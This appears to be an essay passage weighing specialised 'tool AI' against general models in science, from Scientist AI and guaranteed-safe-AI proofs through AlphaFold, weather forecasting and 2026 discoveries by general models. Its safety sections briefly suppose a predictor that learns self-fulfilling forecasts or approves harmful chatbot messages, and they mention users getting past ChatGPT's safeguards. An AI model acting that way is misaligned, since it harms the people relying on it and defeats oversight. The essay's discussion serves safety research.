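Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worked out the idea in mathematical detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would label the training data so that the system doesn't mistake what people say for what is true. If a website's author writes that a patch is safe, the data would record that the author wrote this. The system would separately assign a probability to the patch being safe.

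They would also never reward a prediction based on what happens after somebody acts on it. Otherwise, a system that forecasts bank runs might learn to make forecasts that cause them, because those forecasts would then prove accurate.

From assumptions like these, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, after grouping randomly generated, untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. If both are small, a dangerous predictor is unlikely.

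They expect the first number to be tiny because a harmful scheme would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To do severe harm on a large scale, it might have to approve 100 bad messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make them all.

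The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration. The figure is rather optimistic, because a predictor with a single wrong belief about how lonely people respond to praise might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. In practice, nobody can directly calculate either of the two numbers. Researchers could show that the first is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that it is small.

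The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, errors caused by missing data, or agents that people build around the predictor, for instance by repeatedly having it predict an agent's next action and then taking that action.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a system of this kind. The organisation started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the system as "built to watch, judge, and block" the models that companies already run. That is its purpose, but in the mathematical paper, dated July 2026, Bengio and colleagues argue for such a system and don't present a finished one. They state what the data-labelling software must do without giving a complete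 algorithm, and they leave much of the experimental testing to future work. In November 2026 Be Giant still described the honest AI as under construction.

Some of the parts have worked on a small scale. Researchers have trained neural networks to propose theories of cause and effect and to weight them roughly correctly. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this work covered only short theories in particular fields and used networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

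They also planned to adapt an existing leading model into a safety check for other AI systems. It could be ready sooner, but it would start from a model that had learned by imitating people, which Bengio wants to avoid.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, although Bengio is a co-author. It allows an AI to have goals but calls for a guarantee, before the AI acts, that its actions will stay within stated limits.

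Their scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

One example is a laboratory that makes DNA to order. The world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. Before the laboratory filled each order, the system would have to show that the risk of harmful use was below a set limit.

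Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testers can miss things. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Proofs also don't require people to trust or understand whatever produced them. An AI might need great ingenuity to find a proof, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and people can read that program themselves.

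Engineers can already prove that some robots will avoid collisions, or that a control system will keep a drone within a safe region, given a model of the machine's surroundings. Researchers have also used AI to translate some simple programs from one programming language to another, with a proof that the new program does the same job. One of the more ambitious items on the paper's list is a "climate agent" that would design ways to stabilise the climate and verify that they wouldn't harm the ecosystem. To verify this, somebody would have to define a healthy ecosystem mathematically.

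AI has become much better at mathematics since 2024, which should make the verifier easier to build but helps less with the specification. Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. The company could instead prove something simpler, such as that the chatbot never names certain drugs, but even a valid proof of that wouldn't rule out harmful advice.

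Building the world model is also difficult, particularly if an AI has to learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would learn world models that engineers can formally analyse. It cites separate successes, such as learned models whose error researchers can measure, but presents the complete system as a vision.

### What a proof tells us about the physical world

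A proof about a program applies to the physical world only if the world model is accurate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps guarantees safety in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose engineers prove that a robot won't hurt anyone over 1,000 steps, and their model has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong at each step. The guarantee is then only about 37%. To raise it to 99%, they would need a model with a one-in-100,000 chance of error per step. The robot may well be safer than this, since an error in the model needn't cause an accident, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

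Even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells, which scientists have to discover by observation. The computer that runs the program is a physical object too, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware.

A world model that usually predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Yu (2026), points out that errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, and that these errors can persist when the system updates itself.

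Dalrymple and colleagues know about most of these problems. They would include uncertainty in the model and allow for a range of human actions instead of trying to predict exactly what people will do. They would also monitor the system in use and hand over to a simpler backup if the world stopped matching the model. A self-driving car needs such a backup because it can't just switch off on a motorway.

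They also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI is as dangerous as people fear, since an AI would need one to carry out a complicated plan against humanity. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI would need only one plan that worked, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. People might also be unable to understand the AI's model.

Proofs are more convincing when they concern what happens mostly inside a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted place or after a permitted time. These are modest compared with a climate agent, but the chips would be very useful to a government that wanted to enforce a limit on AI.

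### A drug search, step by step

A composite system could draw on all three designs. Drexler argues that medical research consists of many different jobs, and that developers would have no good reason to give them all to one system. He is responding to other writers' worry that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments.

Suppose that a university laboratory wants a new antibiotic. It might divide the work like this.

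| Stage | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aim | Summarises which infections lack good treatments | Which infection to work on, how much to spend and what side effects would be tolerable |
| 2. Target | Searches the literature and lists bacterial proteins that a drug might attack, with the evidence for each | Which protein to attack |
| 3. Design | Predicts the protein's shape, generates 10,000 molecules that might bind to it and discards those that fail preset tests | The tests, before the run starts; nobody reviews each molecule |
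| 4. Selection | Estimates how effective and how poisonous each remaining molecule would be, and blocks any that could make a good weapon | Which 50 molecules to make, and what to do about the blocked ones |
| 5. Experiment | Directs a robot that can use only approved chemicals and procedures | Whether to start the robot, and whether to stop it |
| 6. Next round | Compares the results with the predictions and suggests another batch | Whether to continue, choose another protein or give up |
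| 7. Testing in animals and people | Prepares the evidence and looks for signs of harm | Scientists, ethics committees and regulators decide whether to proceed, and patients decide whether to take part |

Stages 2, 3 and 4 use separate services in Drexler's sense, and a Scientist AI could do the blocking in stage 4. Engineers could try to prove that the stage 5 robot's software will never order a chemical that isn't on the list. They couldn't prove in the same way that the antibiotic is safe to swallow, so stage 7 is still needed. People might not be able to understand how some of the parts work internally, but *Keep the Future Human* allows this as long as none of the parts is close to AGI and people can follow what the whole system is doing.

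The table makes human control look more secure than it may be. A chemist who approves all 50 suggestions every week without reading the reasons has little control over the research. Drexler thinks AI could also help reviewers by explaining each research plan's likely effects on people and pointing out what they would probably object to. His rule for advice matters too, because a service trained to get its suggestions accepted would soon learn what chemists like to see.

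The laboratory will be most tempted to automate stage 6, because each round stops until someone makes that decision. Letting the software choose each new batch and start the robot will speed up the search, but it will also make the whole system a narrow agent, even if none of its parts is an agent by itself.

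## What have specialised AI systems achieved in science?

The antibiotic search relies on software that can predict a protein's shape. Such software exists, and it is the best evidence that narrow AI can change a science. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and its creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Other narrow systems forecast the weather, predict what genetic mutations do and propose new crystals, with results that range from excellent to disputed.

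### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that affects what the protein can attach to and what it does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and may cost $100,000 or more, according to the economists Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. In about 50 years, scientists had worked out roughly 130,000 shapes, covering less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they knew.

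A computer can't try every shape a protein could take. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes, and checking them all at ten trillion a second would take longer than the age of the universe.

AlphaFold relies on evidence from evolution instead. Related proteins in different species have slightly different sequences. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together, even if they are far apart along the chain. Suppose that in mice the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 have opposite electric charges, which hold them together. If the charge at position 12 is reversed in fish, the charge at position 80 will often be reversed too, because otherwise the two amino acids would repel each other. A pattern like this across hundreds of species suggests that positions 12 and 80 are close together in the folded protein.

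*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system uses such clues. AlphaFold first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. It also builds a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to represent how the positions are arranged in space. A neural network repeatedly updates each table using the other. Its design encourages the entries for different pairs to be consistent. For example, if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

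A final stage turns the tables into a position and orientation for every amino acid, and the system feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score, so biologists know which parts of the prediction to distrust.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit their results. It then used the network to predict about 350,000 more structures, and trained a new network on a mixture of real structures and confident predictions. A training run took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. DeepMind finished about two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it evidently didn't need help from a powerful general model.

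### The 2020 test and the database

Since 1994, researchers have held a contest called CASP every two years. Teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have determined but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. One of the main scores runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the protein a team has put in roughly the right place. The assessors consider a prediction that scores 90 about as good as an experimental result.

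Hill and Stein report that winning teams' average scores rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein.

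DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) put 365,000 predicted protein structures online in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. The latest total in EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* is 241,070,489. In 2026 the two organisations added predicted structures for about 1.7 million pairs of identical proteins that work together, according to Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*. One slime mould protein, for example, looks shapeless by itself, but two copies wind around each other and form a stable structure.

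DeepMind left viral proteins out of the original AlphaFold database because it had some worries about misuse, even though AlphaFold is the standard example of harmless narrow AI.

### What changed in the laboratory

Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures that scientists deposited from 2017 to early 2024 and found no slowdown after AlphaFold's release, even though biologists could now download predicted structures instead of running slow, expensive experiments. Experimenters as a whole also did not move noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

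Some of them may prefer to carry on with work they are good at, but the predictions also have shortcomings. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's usual shape, while a drug designer may need to know its shape with a particular molecule attached.

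AlphaFold has made some experiments easier rather than replacing them. In X-ray crystallography, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of a protein and work out the protein's structure from the resulting pattern. This is much quicker if they can start from a similar structure, which used to mean one that somebody had already solved but can now be a prediction. By early 2024, AlphaFold was supplying the starting structure over half the time for proteins with no similar solved structure, and about 10% of the time for other proteins. These figures cover only cases where scientists used this method and reported what they had started from.

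AlphaFold has also helped biologists who don't determine structures themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a sperm protein, Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. The prediction led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and they confirmed this with further experiments.

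To measure this wider effect, Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose 16 to 25% relative to the second, and the increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024. Because the comparison is relative, some of the gain may come from scientists changing which proteins they study rather than doing more research overall.

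Leading scientists to study new subjects can be valuable in itself. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that unfamiliar proteins had been making up a shrinking share of the new structures experimenters determined. The share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. AlphaFold is a likely cause, because the change was concentrated in papers that cited it and in proteins whose structures it predicted with confidence.

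The largest figure comes from *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. The study found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method and the report.

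AlphaFold users submitted nearly 50% more structures, yet the total hardly changed. One possible explanation is that the most productive scientists adopted AlphaFold first, as research cited by Hill and Stein suggests. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for such differences but say they can't establish causation. The effect may also be real but too small to notice in the total. Sun and colleagues link about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold. If those scientists would otherwise have produced a third fewer, the field's output would have risen by only about 7%.

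So far there is little sign of an effect on drug discovery. Hill and Stein looked for an increase in early tests of possible drugs on proteins with newly predicted structures and found none, although their estimates are imprecise and companies keep much of this work secret. They suspect that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough. Before anyone tries to design a drug for a protein, biologists have to find out what it does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals.

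### Weather forecasts

Forecasters traditionally use supercomputers to simulate the atmosphere with the equations of physics. AI forecasting models instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to go six hours further, and so on. Its successor GenCast (2024) produces many forecasts from the same starting point, so forecasters can see how uncertain the outlook is.

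These models have already been overtaken. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, had been running GraphCast and other outside models as experiments. It stopped in May 2026, when it upgraded its own AI system, the AIFS (ECMWF, 2026).

The AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, began issuing single forecasts in February 2025 and sets of 51 forecasts in July. ECMWF (2025) reported that the sets beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and took less than a tenth of the time and about a thousandth of the energy to produce. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the 2026 version also predicts ocean waves, with errors in wave height about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based system.

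But the AIFS still needs the physics-based system. It learned from more than 40 years of weather records that ECMWF had reconstructed with the help of physical models, and each forecast begins with a physics-based estimate of the current weather. When ECMWF changed how it makes that estimate, the old AIFS made larger errors in tests, up to 20% larger for air temperature near the ground, because its starting data no longer resembled the data it had learned from. Clare and colleagues fixed most of this by training the new version on examples of the new data. The physics-based system also showed finer detail in 2025, with a grid spacing of 9 kilometres compared with 31 for the AIFS.

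The dependence may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental model that makes forecasts directly from observations. In December 2026 ECMWF also announced experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

By September 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted the paths of that year's storms better than any other publicly available model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that it also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the second season running. DeepMind says the model can give an extra day of warning, and in August it released the model for anyone to use. Lowry (2026) points out in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that other AI models do less well, so DeepMind's results should not be taken as typical.

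eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that human forecasters still make the official predictions. Supporters of tool AI want this arrangement, but Lowry's comparison raises the possibility that it makes forecasts of a storm's path worse. Forecasters increasingly use AI models themselves, so if their own predictions are still less accurate than the models', their changes may be the reason. There are other reasons to keep people in charge, such as the need to decide which towns to evacuate, which depends on more than the forecast.

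Researchers disagree about how well AI predicts record-breaking weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts a study that found AI models worse than physics-based models at predicting record heat, cold and wind with another that found them slightly better at predicting the most extreme 5% of heat and wind.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) took a probabilistic approach and found that AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, missing far fewer records. Asking each model for probabilities and scoring them on every day is fairer than checking only the days when a record fell, because a model that predicted a record every day would look excellent on those days alone. The result is good evidence that AI models forecast record heat better, but it doesn't settle whether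 they do so for cold or wind.

### The effects of mutations

Only about 2% of human DNA contains instructions for making proteins. Much of the rest helps control when and where the body uses those instructions, and scientists often can't tell what a mutation there will do. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system for predicting these effects.

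AlphaGenome takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts what laboratory instruments would measure along it, such as how active each gene is. Scientists can study a mutation by comparing the predictions for the sequence with and without it. The system predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse DNA. According to Nature Asia (2026), it matched or beat the best existing models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting a mutation's effects.

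The AlphaGenome system learned from just two examples, the standard human and mouse genomes. Kosiorek calls this remarkable in *AlphaGenome*, but it is less remarkable than it sounds, because each genome has about three billion letters and laboratories had already measured thousands of things along them.

AlphaGenome is probably too new for anyone to have measured its effect on genetics, as economists have done for AlphaFold in its field. It also predicts only an early step in how a mutation might cause disease. A geneticist who learns that a mutation makes a gene less active in the liver still has to find out whether this makes anyone ill.

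### The dispute over new materials

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a system for discovering crystals, had found 2.2 million new structures. GNoME uses a neural network to estimate the energy of candidate crystals, because a crystal with low enough energy won't break down into other substances. The researchers checked the best candidates with a slower calculation based on quantum physics and used the results to train the network for another round. About 381,000 of the 2.2 million remained after excluding those that were less stable than other new candidates.

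The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a random sample of these. 404 Media reports that none met their test of being credible, useful and novel. They said they had yet to find any "strikingly novel compounds", though they expected the list to contain some. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", a word they would keep for things with some demonstrated use. Cheetham later told Nature that they had found "quite a lot of things that were ridiculous".

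DeepMind stood by all its claims, according to Silicon Republic, but the criticism has continued. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* reports that critics have called for the journal to retract the paper because they say many of the supposedly new crystals were duplicates.

A related project, a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab, had similar trouble. It reported making more than 40 new materials that computers had predicted, but Widdowson and Kurlin cite a review that concluded that none were new and that the laboratory had misidentified most of them.

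GNoME's list of 381,000 candidates could still be valuable even if only a few hundred prove useful. It includes 528 possible lithium conductors that might improve batteries. But somebody has to find the useful ones, and the calculation that put them on the list doesn't help much with that.

### Where narrow AI works well

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that AI like AlphaFold does best when a problem has a defined objective, a vast number of possible answers, and plenty of data or a good simulation. The other systems mostly fit this description. They also relied on people to choose the problem and check the answers. GNoME had problems where the checking was weakest.

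| System | What it learned from | How researchers score it | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Solved structures and related sequences | Distance from the experimental structure | What the protein does, and how it moves |
| AIFS | Decades of weather records | Difference from the weather that followed | What people should do about the forecast |
| AlphaGenome | Laboratory measurements along two genomes | Agreement with measurements and known effects of mutations | Whether a mutation causes disease |
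| GNoME | Calculated energies of crystals | Calculated stability | Whether anyone can make the crystal, or would want it |

The 130,000 protein structures that scientists had solved would cost about $13 billion to produce again, at $100,000 each. The biologists who spent decades on them weren't trying to train an AI, and most fields have no comparable data. Governments could pay for more archives like this, but some would take a long time to build. For example, a company that wanted to predict which treatments slow human ageing would need to follow people for decades to learn whether its predictions were right.

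Other fields have plenty of data but no agreed way to score an answer. Historians have millions of documents and still argue about what caused the First World War, so a system trained on them would have no answer key to learn from. Even in the natural sciences, a new theory often changes what researchers think is worth measuring. CASP could test AlphaFold because biologists already agreed on what counted as a correct structure.

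Scientists may also neglect questions that don't suit AI. Sun and colleagues argue that this risk depends on where a tool helps most. If it works best on familiar subjects, it will draw researchers towards them. AlphaFold drew researchers towards less familiar proteins because it could often predict the shape of a protein unlike any that experimenters had solved, if it had enough related sequences. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found a similar shift but couldn't rule out that biologists are now concentrating too much on problems that suit AI.

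### Can science advance quickly without AGI?

Specialised AI systems have advanced science in some fields. People have used them to solve a 50-year-old problem in biology and to make weather forecasts better and far cheaper to produce. A ban on superintelligence needn't affect these systems.

It is harder to say how much of science could advance this way. AlphaFold and the weather models are famous because they succeeded, but a laboratory that trains a useless model may never publish it. Without a count of the failures, we can't tell how often narrow AI works. Fame doesn't guarantee success either, since GNoME was also famous and looked like a similar success only for a while.

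AlphaFold's later history gives a better idea of what to expect, because researchers have measured the effects on a whole field. AlphaFold has substantially changed which proteins people study, but the total number of experimental structures has barely changed, and there has not been enough time to develop the hoped-for drugs, which usually takes 10 to 15 years. This is a good result for one tool in its first few years, but much less than the general acceleration of science that some people expect from AGI.

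But AGI would also have to wait for cells to grow and for clinical trials to finish, though it might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. It could help more with the work between the steps, such as noticing that a sperm protein nobody had connected with reproduction might explain how an egg recognises sperm. Pauli's team did that themselves, with AlphaFold's help. Scientists in a tool-AI world would have to keep doing such work themselves, unless general models short of AGI could give them the same help. Some of these models have already made discoveries of their own.

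## Which recent discoveries came from general models?

The best-known discoveries of 2026 came from general models, which companies often ran as teams of agents. AlphaFold, a specialised system, solved a famous problem, so supporters of a tool-AI world can reasonably hope for the same in other fields, but the 2026 discoveries make this harder to believe. Most of the evidence on how these general systems worked comes from the companies that built them, which have a reason to stress how little help the models needed.

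### Mathematics

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. OpenAI attributes the result to a general-purpose reasoning model that it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Staff gave it a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

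In September, OpenAI used far more computing power on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), roughly 10,000 agents worked on it at a cost of millions of dollars. The company began after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two other similarly famous problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing closely related research, and Buckmaster questioned whether their work had shown OpenAI which direction to take. If it had, people supplied an important part of the solution.

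On 6 October, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI listed 372 successes, 63% of them full solutions. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, each success cost about eleven times as much, which is still cheap for a research paper.

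Twelve days later an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and holds that waves can focus extremely strongly only for a short time. *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019 and that the new proof covers every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. The key step was to construct a new auxiliary equation.

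OpenAI contacted outside experts only after it had the proof and a computer-checked version, so they had no part in finding it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking experts to organise groups to make sense of them. The model that found the proof was probably general, like the one behind the May result.

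The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any point can differ from the standard estimate. Alpöge proved it with Claude, Anthropic's general model, and announced the proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. At one point it suggested chaining together mathematical operations, with the number of operations growing as the square root of the problem's size, so a sum over the first million numbers would need a thousand in a row.

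Claude had failed at the same problem in August, when a staff member simply challenged it to try. The hypothesis can also be stated as a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude raised the proportion of these zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but the models and the mathematics had also progressed. His timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins with one of OpenAI's October results.

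In December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space. Spinning a globe, for example, moves most of its points but leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of it in place, and the answer is no. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an internal Claude research model gets credit for the paper and the computer-checked proof, while Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

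### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a browser check that a website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a US government competition for new standards, where it survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it for an attack, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. It does, and using it reduces the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.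 The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in unusual detail who did what. Several Claude agents reviewed the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages in a closed computing environment. One agent considered the crucial idea but rejected it too early, and another found out how to make it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly managed the project, for example by advising the agents on how to keep track of their ideas.

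Anthropic's second result needed even less expert help, but a lot of encouragement. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. In its first runs, Claude reported that there was nothing to find. A researcher told it to look for something worth publishing, refused to let it switch to another cipher and reminded it that easy results wouldn't do. Claude eventually made the best attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. People chose the problem and insisted on a high standard, but they didn't supply the mathematics.

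### The search for a new CRISPR

CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that nobody yet knew what the system did.

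Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's reported discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

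If Mestre is right about the match, biologists could find the system without 950 agents. That would support the case for tool AI, although the Copenhagen team also used a general model, and it isn't clear how much Claude contributed. If he is also right about the guidance, the search is a poor example of what agents can do by themselves. Either way, this example gives the least support of any here to the view that science needs autonomous AI, because biologists already have ordinary programs that look for repeated patterns in DNA, and a laboratory still has to find out what the enzymes are for.

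### Could specialised systems have done it?

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the obvious specialised rival to general models in mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. A language model first translated a huge number of problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then trained on them by trial and error. The computer accepted or rejected each proof, so no human had to mark them. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The full paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. A month earlier, the company Harmonic had released a similar system, Aristotle, which it called a "mathematical superintelligence".

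AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, designs algorithms. Users supply a program and a way of scoring it. General language models suggest changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which dated from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve is a hybrid because it uses suggestions from general models to do a narrow task.

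AlphaEvolve probably couldn't have proved the local smoothing conjecture, because it relies on scores that show when one attempt is slightly better than another, and nobody has a way to score a partly correct proof. The HAWK attack suits it better. Earlier researchers had already identified what to look for, and a computer can quickly test whether a proposed symmetry is real, so someone who had read their work could have started a narrow search. But a pass-or-fail test gives such a search little guidance, and Claude's agents also worked out how to turn the symmetry into a working attack.

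AlphaProof could in principle search for a proof of any statement that can be written in Lean, but it took up to three days on some of the Olympiad problems, whose solutions are short and use familiar ideas. The Riemann proof draws on many parts of number theory, and Alpöge was astonished at how much mathematics it needed. General models have been trained on that literature. A specialised prover could be too, but a system trained on most of mathematics, including the English, French and German prose around the formulas, would no longer be very specialised.

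OpenAI's results show that special training in mathematics is unnecessary, but specialised systems might have made the same discoveries. AI companies have put most of their money into general models, and nobody knows what a theorem prover with the same budget would have achieved.

A more encouraging example comes from biology, where researchers use specialised models to design binders, small proteins that attach to a target in the body, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that experts usually spend days or weeks running these models for each target, and that Claude took over much of this work. It produced successful binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 22 to 35% of its designs attached as intended, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside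 firms made and tested the proteins. Without Claude, experts could still have run the same specialised models, but they would have needed more time and might have had more failures.

### What a tool-AI world would have to permit

The table below lists, for each result, the minimum that a tool-AI world would probably have to allow to get it in roughly the same way.

| Result | Who or what did the work | What would have to be legal |
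|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | A general model; people chose the problems and checked the proof | A general model that answers questions |
| OpenAI's October results | An OpenAI model, for about three hours each; people posed the problems | Probably a general model that answers questions |
| Local smoothing | An OpenAI model; experts arrived afterwards | A general model, perhaps run as an agent |
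| Invariant subspace problem | An internal Claude model; people confirmed the argument | A general model, perhaps run as an agent |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with a mathematician guiding the approach | A general model for the ideas, and almost certainly an agent for the computer-checked proof |
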